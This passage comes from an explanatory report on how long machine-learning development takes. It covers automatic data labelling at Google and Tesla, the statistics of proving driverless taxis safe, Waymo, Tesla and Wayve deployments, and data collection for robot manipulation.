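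Skill at writing rules seems to matter a good deal. Snorkel's developers wrote eleven rules and scored 54.2 on the same task, exactly matching their score from the full hand-labelled collection. Rules also suit the task of finding married couples unusually well, because a few phrases identify most of them. I would not expect the same result for photographs, where an expert can't easily write down what to look for.

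### Ten rules or 80,000 labels

Google's engineers used an enlarged version of Snorkel, called DryBell, on two text classifiers. One detects a topic, and the other detects mentions of a product category. A single developer wrote the rules for each.

| | Topic | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10 | 8 |
| Examples labelled by the rules | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
| Hand labels needed for the same accuracy | About 80,000 | About 12,000 |
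| Hand labels still used for development and testing | About 22,000 | About 27,000 |

More hand labels still gave better results. A topic classifier trained on 175,000 of them was 4.6 F1 points ahead of the one trained on rules, and a product classifier trained on 50,000 was 5.1 points ahead. For products, the team also used more hand labels for development and testing than the rules replaced. (Bach and colleagues report that this classifier beat one trained on its 14,000 development examples, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 12,000.)

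Bach and colleagues say that DryBell cuts development time and cost by a factor of ten, but they say only that the developer spent "a short time" on the topic rules. At ten seconds each, the rate in the Stanford study, 80,000 labels would take 222 hours, which ten people could finish in three days. Most of the calendar time that DryBell saves must therefore be time otherwise spent writing instructions, training labellers and waiting in queues, which Bach and colleagues did not measure.

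The rules also drew on years of earlier work at Google. Some used an existing model that sorts pages into broad topics or one that recognises names. Others looked up translations in the company's database of facts. When the team removed every rule that depended on these resources, leaving only simple patterns, the topic classifier scored 14% below one trained on the 11,000 development examples, and the product classifier scored 37% below its equivalent. A company without Google's models might do better to pay for labels.

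### Stanley's laser labelled its camera images

Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford University, won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race organised by the US military's research agency. Its roof-mounted lasers detected obstacles up to about 22 metres away, which was far enough to drive at 25 miles per hour, but the team thought the car needed to reach 35 to finish in time. A camera had a much longer range, but the team had no reliable description of what a desert road looks like, because dust, light and the road surface change along the route.

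Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, describe how the laser supplied the labels, so nobody had to label images of the desert by hand. The software found the part of the camera image showing ground that the laser had identified as clear, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead. It treated the colours there as examples of road and searched for similar colours further away, often as far as 70 metres. The software renewed these examples as the car moved, so it adjusted from pavement to grass in under a second.

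Until Stanley drove on grass, the software had no labelled examples of it as a drivable surface and treated it as off the road. The team therefore never let the camera steer. If the camera found no clear road within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour, so a wrong label delayed the car by a few seconds.

Stanley's developers also used a person's driving to tune the laser software. They labelled the ground he drove over as clear and a strip on each side as obstacles, although much of each strip was flat. These crude labels, together with a better model of the laser's errors, cut the share of clear ground that the software mistook for obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002%. Elon Musk later argued that Tesla's customers are likewise "labeling reality" as they drive through a junction, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases new footage of auto labeling tool for its self-driving effort* (2021).

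### Tesla's 12 hours and 5 million hours

Tesla first paid an outside company to label its driving data. It then built its own team, which had grown to more than 1,000 people by 2021, according to the Texas broadcaster KVIA. The team started by labelling single images, then moved on to labelling a three-dimensional model of the scene, where one label for a kerb applies to every camera and every moment. Karpathy thought that computers are good at reconstructing geometry and people are good at recognising what things are, CleanTechnica (2021) reported.

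The automatic labelling system processes recordings after the drive, so it can use later frames to label earlier ones, while the car has to decide immediately from what it has recorded so far. For example, a cyclist hidden behind a van in one frame may be in plain view two seconds later. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) describes clips of 45 to 60 seconds, which the software can search forwards and backwards.

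At a public event in September 2022, Tesla's engineers described how they label lanes. Software first works out each car's exact path and the shape of the road from its cameras. It then aligns recordings from different cars that passed through the same place and merges them into one model, and a person checks and finalises the labels. After that, the software only has to align each new trip with the finished model, so even a drive on a foggy night gets labels based on clearer drives. In L0rdCha0s's machine-made transcript, *Tesla AI Day 2022 Transcription with Whisper*, an engineer claims that this replaced 5 million hours of manual labelling with 12 hours on a computer cluster, for 10,000 trips.

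This is Tesla's own figure, from an event that *Tesla AI Day 2022* (McLellan, 2022) describes as mainly for recruiting engineers. The ratio of 5 million to 12 is more than 400,000, but it compares hours of human work with elapsed time on many machines. The engineer also said that the system takes 30 minutes to label a trip. At that rate, 10,000 trips take 5,000 hours of processing, so to finish in 12 hours the cluster must have handled more than 400 trips at once. McLellan reports that Tesla had 4,000 graphics processors for automatic labelling.

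The 5 million hours are doubtful too. They come to 500 hours per trip, but the same engineer said moments later that manual labelling takes "several hours". He may have been thinking of an older method when he gave the larger figure, since he also said that each new method had been nearly 100 times as productive as the last. If "several" means five, the 10,000 trips would take 50,000 hours, and Tesla's 1,000 labellers could finish them in a little over a week. Automatic labelling would then have saved Tesla a great deal in wages and about a week of calendar time per batch.

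Development time fell by much less than labelling time, because labelling is only one term (L) in the formula. Tesla's engineers also had to build the labelling system, which began as one person's script and grew to run 20 million small processing steps a day.

Another talk at the event suggests how long a full cycle took. When Tesla's cars kept mistaking parked cars at turns for waiting traffic, engineers collected similar scenes, corrected the labels of 13,900 clips and retrained the network. That year they had made five updates to the network that judges whether vehicles are moving, or about one every eight weeks. The talk doesn't cover what took the time, but it is very unlikely to have been labelling, since 10,000 trips could be labelled in half a day.

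Tesla used much of the gain to label more data. The lane engineer wanted tens of millions of trips from perhaps a million junctions. At 10,000 trips every 12 hours, labelling ten million would take 500 days unless Tesla bought more computers.

### The people who still label

In June 2022, three months before that event, Tesla laid off about 200 people who worked on its driver-assistance system, many of them labellers. Fortune (2022) reported, however, that Tesla's labelling teams in Buffalo were still growing. Four years later, after Tesla had moved to a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, hundreds of its employees in Utah were still marking up video by hand. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* draws on interviews with nine former labellers and a former engineer. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

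The Utah team roughly doubled to about 300 people before Tesla launched its driverless taxis in Austin, according to 24tv.ua's *Tesla обещает революцию без водителя, но даже ее работники боятся Full Self-Driving*. Jacobs's *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* reports that teams spent weeks recording particular routes and labelling their lane markings, kerbs and traffic signals. These accounts come from former employees and may not describe the whole operation. Still, Tesla hired more labellers when it had to make its cars reliable in one city, even though it has perhaps the largest automatic labelling system in the industry.

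### How labelling errors reach the trained network

Random labelling mistakes do fairly little harm. If an automatic labeller misses one stop sign in ten at random, a network trained on its labels gets nine correct examples for every wrong one and can learn what a stop sign looks like. If the labeller always misses signs behind branches, the network has no correct example of such a sign and learns to ignore them. Evaluation won't reveal the mistake if the same labeller marked the test images.

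A person therefore has to check a sample. If someone checks 3,000 labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence). At ten seconds per label, this takes a little over eight hours. But if a dangerous kind of scene makes up one in 10,000 of the data, there is about a 74% chance that the sample contains none. An engineer who wants to check rare cases has to find them first, and so has to know what to look for.

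Rules are especially likely to miss unusual wording. In a project with the US Food and Drug Administration, Ratner and colleagues used 16 rules to find chemical reactions in scientific abstracts. The combined rules found 22% of the reactions, and a network trained on their labels found 39%.

Automatic labels work best when the labeller has information that the model being trained lacks. Stanley's laser measured the ground directly, and Tesla's software can use footage of what happened next. A half-trained network that labels new pictures for its own further training has no such extra information. Airbus's Wayfinder engineers concluded that this approach is "usually bound to fail" early in a project, because the network misses many objects and detects others that aren't there.

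Wayfinder's engineers started with hand labelling, found it too slow even with online workers, and switched to computer graphics and rules. They could then generate hundreds of thousands of simulated images in hours or days, with exact labels because the software had placed every object. Acubed notes that carmakers can skip some of this work by starting from public driving data, but that nobody had published comparable data for aircraft. As with weather forecasting, a project's speed depended on whether someone else had already collected the data.

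Large general-purpose models partly change this, since a new project can now use a mature existing model to label its data. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), Griffin and colleagues used ready-made models that connect images with text to label photographs, then trained small detectors on those labels. On several public datasets, these detectors did nearly as well as ones trained on human labels. But everyday photographs are the easiest case, because the large models were trained on so many of them.

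Even a low rate of errors in labelling text can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Even with the best models, about one in three of the hypotheses tested came out differently than with human labels. A spam classifier can tolerate such errors more easily than a study that depends on a small difference between two groups, so a team can't judge a labeller by its average accuracy alone.

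### Quick to build, expensive to maintain

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that learned systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. A change to one input can alter how the network uses all the others, whereas engineers can usually change one part of an ordinary program without affecting the rest. Sculley and colleagues also estimated that learning code may make up only 5% of a mature system, with the rest connecting it to data and other software. Their paper draws on experience at Google and doesn't compare costs with those of hand-written systems.

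Later studies, mostly based on interviews, support the general picture. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, engineers described regularly retraining their models on fresh data. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, experienced practitioners rated data preparation code as the most troublesome. A fair comparison would need to follow matched learned and hand-engineered systems over several years, which neither study did.

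Automatic labelling can make maintenance easier. When Google widened its product category to include accessories and parts, every old "not in this category" label became unreliable, and even the old positive labels made the new classifier slightly worse. With hand labelling, the team would have had to start again. Instead, one developer wrote eight rules, which DryBell could apply to more than six million examples in under half an hour. The team maintained more than 100 classifiers, so it had good reason to want a quicker way to change them.

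The rules also need upkeep. Other teams at Google maintain the models that DryBell's rules use, and when one team improves its model, labels can change for classifiers that team doesn't know about.

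## Driverless taxis: training the driver and proving it safe

In driving, the gap between training time and development time is unusually wide. Around 1990, a neural network learned in five minutes to keep a van on the road. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took almost twelve years to open a driverless taxi service to the public. By September 2022, Tesla's software could label 10,000 recorded trips in half a day, but the company didn't carry passengers without an employee in the car until more than three years later.

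### Five minutes to learn a road

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, the network that steered the Carnegie Mellon University van. ALVINN took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units and output one of 30 steering directions. It had about 4,950 weights (960 × 5 + 5 × 30), very few by later standards.

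The first version learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took a workstation six hours to draw. Training took another 45 minutes. The van could then follow a 400-metre path at 3.5 miles per hour, but multilane roads would have needed a far more elaborate program to draw the scenes. Pomerleau therefore trained the network while a person drove, using the latest camera picture as the input and the driver's steering as the correct answer. After about five minutes at 4 miles per hour, or a third of a mile, the network could take over the steering.

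A good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera picture to make 14 more, in which the van seemed to be off-centre or at an angle, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. Each training cycle added the original picture and its 14 variants to a store of 200. Training took about 50 cycles and so used about 750 pictures, of which about 50 came straight from the camera.

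ALVINN drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed and more than twice as fast as any other program using sensors had driven it. Pomerleau writes that a programmer doing the same by hand would have to decide which features of the road matter, write a detector for each and work out the steering from their positions, then repeat the work for each new kind of road. It is plausible that training the system took less time, but he didn't time anyone programming one by hand.

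The standard of driving was also low. ALVINN drove for up to half a mile, until it reached a dead end or a difficult junction, and Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road. On one poorly defined dirt road, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to steer mainly by a ditch on the right, which was on the left on the way back.

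### NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving

The chip maker NVIDIA revived the method with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 250,000 weights on about 72 hours of ordinary driving. It learned to reproduce the driver's steering from camera images, without labels for lane markings. Extra cameras on the left and right provided some of the off-centre views that Pomerleau had generated with software.

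On a typical trip from NVIDIA's office in New Jersey to a nearby town, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. It also covered ten miles of motorway without help. The 98% leaves out lane changes and turns from one road into another, and the car's ordinary cruise control managed the speed. For tests in simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted six seconds for every intervention:

autonomy = 1 − (interventions × 6 seconds) / total time

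If a takeover on the road also lasts six seconds, 98% means one every five minutes.

The project was nine months old when they wrote this, though *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dates its start to February 2015, when two engineers joined the company. While the team waited a year for a car that a computer could steer, it collected data and tested networks on a small wheeled robot. The car was driving itself on private roads within about a month of its arrival, and on a hilly public road a day later.

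NVIDIA spent the next four years making the system more reliable. Early versions drove about 10 km on a motorway before a person had to take over, and the best version in mid-2020 managed about 500 km. For this work, NVIDIA built a fleet of cars, each with 12 cameras, and recorded driving in the United States, Japan and Europe. New recordings could take several weeks to become available, and a full training run took about two weeks. Even 500 km is far too little for a taxi company. If a thousand taxis each drove 150 miles (about 240 km) a day, people would have to take over nearly 500 times a day, even if the taxis drove only on motorways.

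NVIDIA also switched to labelling its data by hand. It had trained the network on the human driver's path, which needed no manual labelling, together with artificially shifted pictures, but the car drove poorly on real roads. People therefore marked the lane edges in the recordings, and the network learned to follow the middle of the lane. Other labellers checked their work, because a few wrong labels in critical places could cause unexpected failures. Labelling became more manual as the project matured, whereas the forecast of quick development assumes that it becomes more automatic.

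Fast retraining did help with one problem. In late 2016 the team prepared a demonstration on a closed course in Las Vegas, using data recorded during rainy weather. After the sun came out and the organisers changed the fences and banners, the car no longer stayed in its lane. The team recorded more data on site, retrained the network and drove hundreds of passengers without further trouble. This fix depended on someone noticing the failure, which is much harder across a city than on a small course.

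### Waymo's first city and its fifteenth

Waymo's cars combine learned networks with detailed maps, lasers, radar and a good deal of engineering, so they are neither purely learned nor purely engineered by hand. Google began the project in January 2009. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the cars took ten years to drive their first 10 million miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

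San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), which counts 15 cities in November 2026. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week by 2026, according to TechCrunch figures cited in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size in each city, but Bloomberg estimates cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco and only a few dozen in some newer cities.

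Waymo now takes less than a year to start service in a new city. It announced in November 2025 that it would come to Tampa, Florida, and opened to the public there on 1 September 2026, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). That is a little over nine months, about one-fifteenth of the 141 months that Phoenix took. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Tampa, Denver and San Diego, and that Waymo admitted them only gradually even after the service opened.

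Tampa may have been faster than a typical city. Waymo announced New Orleans and Minneapolis on the same day as Tampa, but it served neither that September. The nine months also exclude any preparation before the announcement. Still, as with AlphaZero and shogi, the later application took a small fraction of the time the first one did.

### Tesla and Wayve drop the hand-written rules

Tesla went further towards pure learning. In early 2024 it began releasing version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, to ordinary customers. According to Tesla's release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Engineers had written that code over several years. The new version still needed an attentive person at the wheel.

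Tesla's taxi service started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with ten to twelve cars and an employee in each. The first driverless miles in Tesla's safety figures date from 22 January 2026, about two years after Tesla removed the hand-written code. Dallas followed about three months later, in April, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). But Tesla had announced in October 2016 that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving. Counting from that announcement, Tesla took more than nine years to run its first driverless taxi, not much less than Waymo took.

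The British company Wayve, founded in 2017, set out to build self-driving software without hand-written driving rules or detailed local maps. In principle this should make it faster to expand to new cities, because nobody has to map them first, and Wayve (2026) advertises a "Global Road Trip" to test its software around the world. Test driving with a person at the wheel is much easier than running a service without one. Wayve and Uber began giving rides in London in September 2026, and Lewis (2026) notes in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that a driver remains on board. The service has 15 cars, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, which summarizes reporting by Autocar.

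In late 2026 the three companies stood as follows:

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 15 US cities | Seven US markets | London |
| Cars | At least 3,600 (September) | More than 1,300 (December) | 15 |
| Safety driver or monitor | No | Often none in Texas and Florida, always one in the San Francisco Bay Area | Always |
| Distance reported | Over 200 million autonomous miles by August | 3.1 million driverless miles by mid-October | None without a safety driver |

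Tesla's fleet figures depend on how the cars are counted. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) found 1,507 Teslas on the Texas register of automated vehicles in November, compared with 1,321 Waymos. Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities total only about 500 cars, so many registered cars probably weren't carrying passengers.

In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari could not establish whether this included rides with a monitor, but it very likely did. The fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September (James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and reached 3.1 million on 18 October, so it drove about 2.1 million in 45 days. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles in the next 45 days, it would have had to drive more than three times as far.

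### Why faster training leaves the test as long as before

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet kills r people per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

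(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Suppose the fleet does get through n miles without a death. To say with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse than r, the chance that a fleet with rate r would have been equally lucky must be 5% or less. This requires

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

With r at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that the most any developer had driven by then was 1.3 million miles, over several years.

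This calculation assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3.0 becomes 4.74. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even longer if the difference is modest. If the cars are truly 20% safer, they would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. That difference is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

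The calculation does not depend on training time, so the requirement would still be 275 million miles if NVIDIA had cut its training run from two weeks to two minutes. Frequent retraining makes the requirement harder to meet, because the miles are strictly evidence only about the version that drove them. A company that replaced its network every month and restarted the count would need thousands of cars to finish any test. In practice, developers assume that a new version is at least as safe as the previous one if it passes the old tests. This is usually reasonable, but retraining can remove an ability that the tests don't cover.

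### What simulation, injury counts and gradual release have delivered

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release, and that developers would need other methods. Simulation is the obvious candidate. Before each road test in 2016, NVIDIA's team ran the network on recordings of about 100 miles of driving. The software redrew each picture to show what the camera would have seen from wherever the network had steered the simulated car. Simulation lets a team repeat the same bend many times at no risk.

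But the method works only near the recorded path and can test only recorded situations. The software also treats the ground as flat, which bends poles and cars beside the road in the redrawn pictures, and a network can learn to infer the car's position from the bent poles instead of the lane. NVIDIA's team once improved the results in simulation and found that the real car drove worse. Simulation is useful for quickly rejecting a bad version but much weaker as proof that a version is safe.

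Injury counts have provided more evidence of safety than death counts, because injury crashes are far more common and a lower rate can be detected in fewer miles. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla reported no injuries in its 3.1 million driverless miles and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. The human rate is therefore one injury crash per 340,000 miles, and by the same formula, about one million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches it. If Tesla's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of 3.1 million miles without an injury would be about one in 9,000.

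The comparison is probably not fair, which weakens it as evidence. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) points out that Tesla keeps its driverless taxis on slow streets in limited areas. The figure also leaves out rides with a monitor and test cars with a driver. Those test cars had four reported crashes in September, two with minor injuries, and Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four from the public.

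Federal filings list 43 crashes in Tesla's taxi service, up from 22 in July. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes rose faster than miles. But the driverless distance grew about eightfold from 380,000 miles in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) to mid-October, which suggests that miles rose faster. However, the 43 crashes include some with a monitor on board, and the driverless distance excludes those rides, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a usable crash rate.

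Waymo has a much longer record. Its crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Of the crashes reported there in 2026, around 80% caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo says its crashes per million miles have fallen each year since 2023. But an average rate can obscure conditions in which automated cars do worse. Researchers at the University of Central Florida found that automated cars crashed five times as often as human drivers at dawn, at dusk and in other poor light, and twice as often while turning.

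Zero injuries is also poor evidence about deaths. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths in 3.1 million miles is 0.03, so a fleet several times as deadly would probably have had none either. Estimating deaths from injuries requires assuming that rare, severe crashes decline along with common, mild ones. That is roughly true for human drivers, but a network might have very few minor crashes and still fail badly in a situation it meets once in 50 million miles.

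Waymo drove at least nine-tenths of its miles after its public launch, as it gradually expanded the service. It had driven about 20 million miles when it opened in Phoenix, one-fourteenth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed, and more than 200 million by August 2026. Even 200 million miles without a death would rule out only a rate above 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. In the formula for development time, gradual release moved most of V to the period after the service began. Customers got the taxis sooner, and they shared the remaining risk with everyone else on the road.

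### The forecasts

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo began driving volunteers from the public in 2017, as he had predicted, but with a safety driver in the car. Public rides without a safety driver came three years later. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in high-volume commercial use by 2021. It never did, and it closed its self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022.

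Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He expected a software update to turn customers' own cars into taxis, with regulatory approval in only some places. Tesla had no robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. In November 2025, its shareholders approved a pay package for Musk that includes a million robotaxis as one of its targets. In December 2026 the fleet had about 1,300 cars, including those with a human monitor.

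Kalra and Paddock's estimate held up better. They estimated that proving safety by test driving would take tens or hundreds of years with the fleets of 2016, and nobody completed such a proof before release. Fleets then grew much faster than they had assumed in their example, mainly because companies put the cars into service without waiting for the proof.

### Learning, rare events, validation or regulation

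The first three parts of the delay are hard to separate, but the effect of regulation is easier to test because the rules differ between places. Texas has allowed cars without a human driver since 2017. Tesla moved its headquarters there in 2021 but carried no passengers without a monitor until 2026, so regulation can't be why Musk's forecast failed in Texas. Regulation does affect where the taxis operate. Most of Tesla's are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions, and California still requires Tesla to have a person at the wheel.

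In London, it is less clear whether regulation or software is keeping the safety driver in the car. Kevin Vincent, who directs a research centre for autonomous vehicles at Coventry University, considers approval the main obstacle to wider use in Britain. Wayve can't remove its drivers without permits, however good its software is. But one of its cars stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of Whitehall, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer round it. While the law requires a safety driver, outsiders can't tell how long the software would need one if the law didn't. UA.News' *Uber and Pony.ai plan to launch robotaxis in London* (2026) reports that Wayve will receive another $300 million from Uber if robotaxis are deployed, starting with London.

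I think rare events account for most of the delay, since learning to steer took only five minutes in 1991 and 72 hours of data in 2016, and Waymo and Tesla both launched without formal proof of a low death rate. The ditch, the sunny day in Las Vegas and the parked car in Whitehall are situations that a person handles without thinking but that the developers had not covered. No one could list such situations in advance, so the companies had to drive until they turned up.

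As with falls by the walking robot Spot, failures become rarer as the car improves, so each evaluation takes longer. Confirming with 95% confidence that a car needs help no more than once in 300 miles takes about 900 miles without a takeover, which ten cars can drive in a day. Confirming a rate of no more than once in 300,000 miles takes about 900,000 miles, or about a year and a half for the same ten cars driving 160 miles a day each. The E in the formula therefore grows with the required standard, and only more cars, or a simulator that people have good reason to trust, can shorten it.

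Once the software no longer needs a human driver, ordinary business problems determine how quickly a robotaxi service can grow. Waymo still can't pick up passengers at Los Angeles airport, where officials want to finish a much-delayed train first, and drivers in San Diego complain that its taxis occupy public chargers. In Nashville, Lyft opened an 80,000-square-foot depot to charge and clean Waymo's cars. Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to grow to a meaningful scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI, according to Sriram in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*.

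## Robot hands: the time it takes to collect data

A human driver uses the same steering and brakes that driverless software will control, so any ordinary trip can supply camera images paired with the right commands. Billions of people handle objects such as cups and shirts every day, but nothing measures how their fingers move or how hard they press, and a robot's arm has different joints. Teams training robots to handle objects therefore have to produce most of the data themselves.

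Walking robots got nearly all their practice in simulators, but simulators are much less reliable for hands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains why in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), also published as an editorial in *Science Robotics*. When a gripper closes on an object, the points of contact keep changing, the materials give slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. Engineers can't measure these accurately enough to simulate them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

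### Collecting demonstrations by hand

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large dataset collected at Google. People remotely operated 13 one-armed robots for 17 months, mostly in mock office kitchens, and recorded about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright". That is about 590 demonstrations per robot per month, or 28 per working day, although a person needs only two to four seconds for such a task.

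The trained network, RT-1, takes an instruction and the six latest camera images as input. Three times a second, it outputs an 11-part command that includes the arm's position and how far the gripper opens. Training raises the probability of the commands that the human operators chose.

After seventeen months of data collection, RT-1 worked well in kitchens much like those it had practised in. In the team's own tests, it carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of 21 new ones, which combined familiar actions and objects in new ways. It completed 59% of tasks in front of unfamiliar backgrounds, such as a new kitchen or a patterned tablecloth. In the hardest test, with new kinds of task and objects in unexpected places in a real kitchen, it succeeded half the time.

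Brohan and colleagues also added simulated recordings of objects that the robot had never handled in reality. The real robot's success rate with those objects rose from 23% to 87% when the simulation had included the skill being tested, and from 7% to 33% when it hadn't. Simulation therefore helped the robot apply practised skills to new objects, but those skills were picking things up and moving them, which takes little delicacy.

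*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024) describes an effort to collect more varied data. Over a year, 50 people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations with 18 identical robot arms on wheeled desks. The recordings total 350 hours, an average of seven hours per person, or about one working day in the whole year. The 16,000 or so failed attempts would add only an hour and a half per person, even if they took as long as the successful ones.

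The team must therefore have spent most of the year on other work. They had to design the equipment and set it up 18 times. For every session, a collector moved the robot to a new place, positioned and calibrated the cameras, and listed possible tasks. After recording for about 20 minutes, the collector moved again. Online workers later wrote up to three descriptions of each demonstration.

Khazatsky and colleagues compare their collection with earlier ones, including MT-Opt, in which robots practised by themselves, and Dobb-E, in which people carried a hand-held gripper:

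| Collection | Recordings | Settings | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Opt | 800,000 | 1 | Robots' own trials |
| RT-1 | 130,000 | 2 | Teleoperation |
| DROID | 76,000 | 564 | Teleoperation |
| Dobb-E | 5,600 | 216 | Hand-held tool |

Collecting varied data seems to be worth the extra effort. Across six tasks in four places, robots trained with DROID did 20% better on average than robots trained with existing data, although the largest existing collection had 1.4 million recordings, 18 times as many as DROID. Forecasts based only on hours of data therefore leave out much of what makes collection slow.

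Once DROID's data existed, other teams could use them without waiting a year to collect their own. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a robot model trained partly on 74,604 of DROID's recordings, after its developers removed long pauses and rewrote the instructions. Companies have also learned to collect data faster. According to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay on a robotics blog, the company Physical Intelligence gathered about 10,000 hours of data in a year for its first model, π0. That is nearly 29 times DROID's total.

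### Robots that practise on their own

A fleet that practises by itself should need fewer people. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a seven-month trial with 53 robots, of which just over 20 ran at once at peak. Each robot drove around an office building until it found some objects. One AI model described the scene in words. A language model then proposed tasks and checked them against written rules, which forbade touching people, animals or sharp objects and attempting anything that needed two arms.

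The robot could attempt a task with a simple hand-written program for picking things up, with RT-2 (a 2023 successor to RT-1), or with a person operating it remotely.

| What controlled the arm | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Person | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

The fleet made 11,000 attempts a month, compared with about 7,600 demonstrations a month for RT-1. But only about 18,000 of the fleet's 77,000 attempts succeeded, or about 2,600 a month. Training by imitation needs successful examples, so for this purpose the automated fleet collected usable data about a third as fast as RT-1's human operators, even though it had more robots.

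The program didn't save much human work per success either. One person usually supervised three to five robots. Four robots that each succeed 21% of the time average 0.84 successes per round of attempts, and one person operating one robot averages 0.82. If all attempts take equally long, supervising four robots is hardly better than operating one, although a person watching eight stationary robots would get twice as many successes. The operators' recordings were also more varied than the program's.

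The trial's developers wanted variety more than volume, and they had some success in getting it. A robot could start work in a new building within a day, and its recordings looked more varied than RT-1's. As a quick check, the developers retrained RT-1 with the new data. Its success rate rose from 0% to 12.5% at picking things up from unfamiliar heights, and from 10% to 30% at wiping. Even the higher rates would be too low for a household robot.

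People also had to reject some unsuitable tasks. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible. The language model's check rejected 17 of these, and the other 14 were all meant for human operators, who turned them down.

RT-2's 4.7% success rate shows how badly a learned model can perform outside the conditions it was trained for. The developers used RT-2 less because of this low rate, so the robots collected little data with the one method that could have improved through practice.

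Robots can also collect data while doing paid work. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages in four years. He estimates that this produced 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. The machines combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as formulas for the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place. This makes them reliable enough for customers to buy, though a few times an hour they drop a package and a person has to help.

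Ambi used its sorting data to develop robots that stack packages, which is quite a different job. Such data is less certain to help with other work, because packages vary much less than the contents of a kitchen drawer, and warehouse robots often lift them with suction cups, which provides no examples of using fingers.

### Recording people instead of robots

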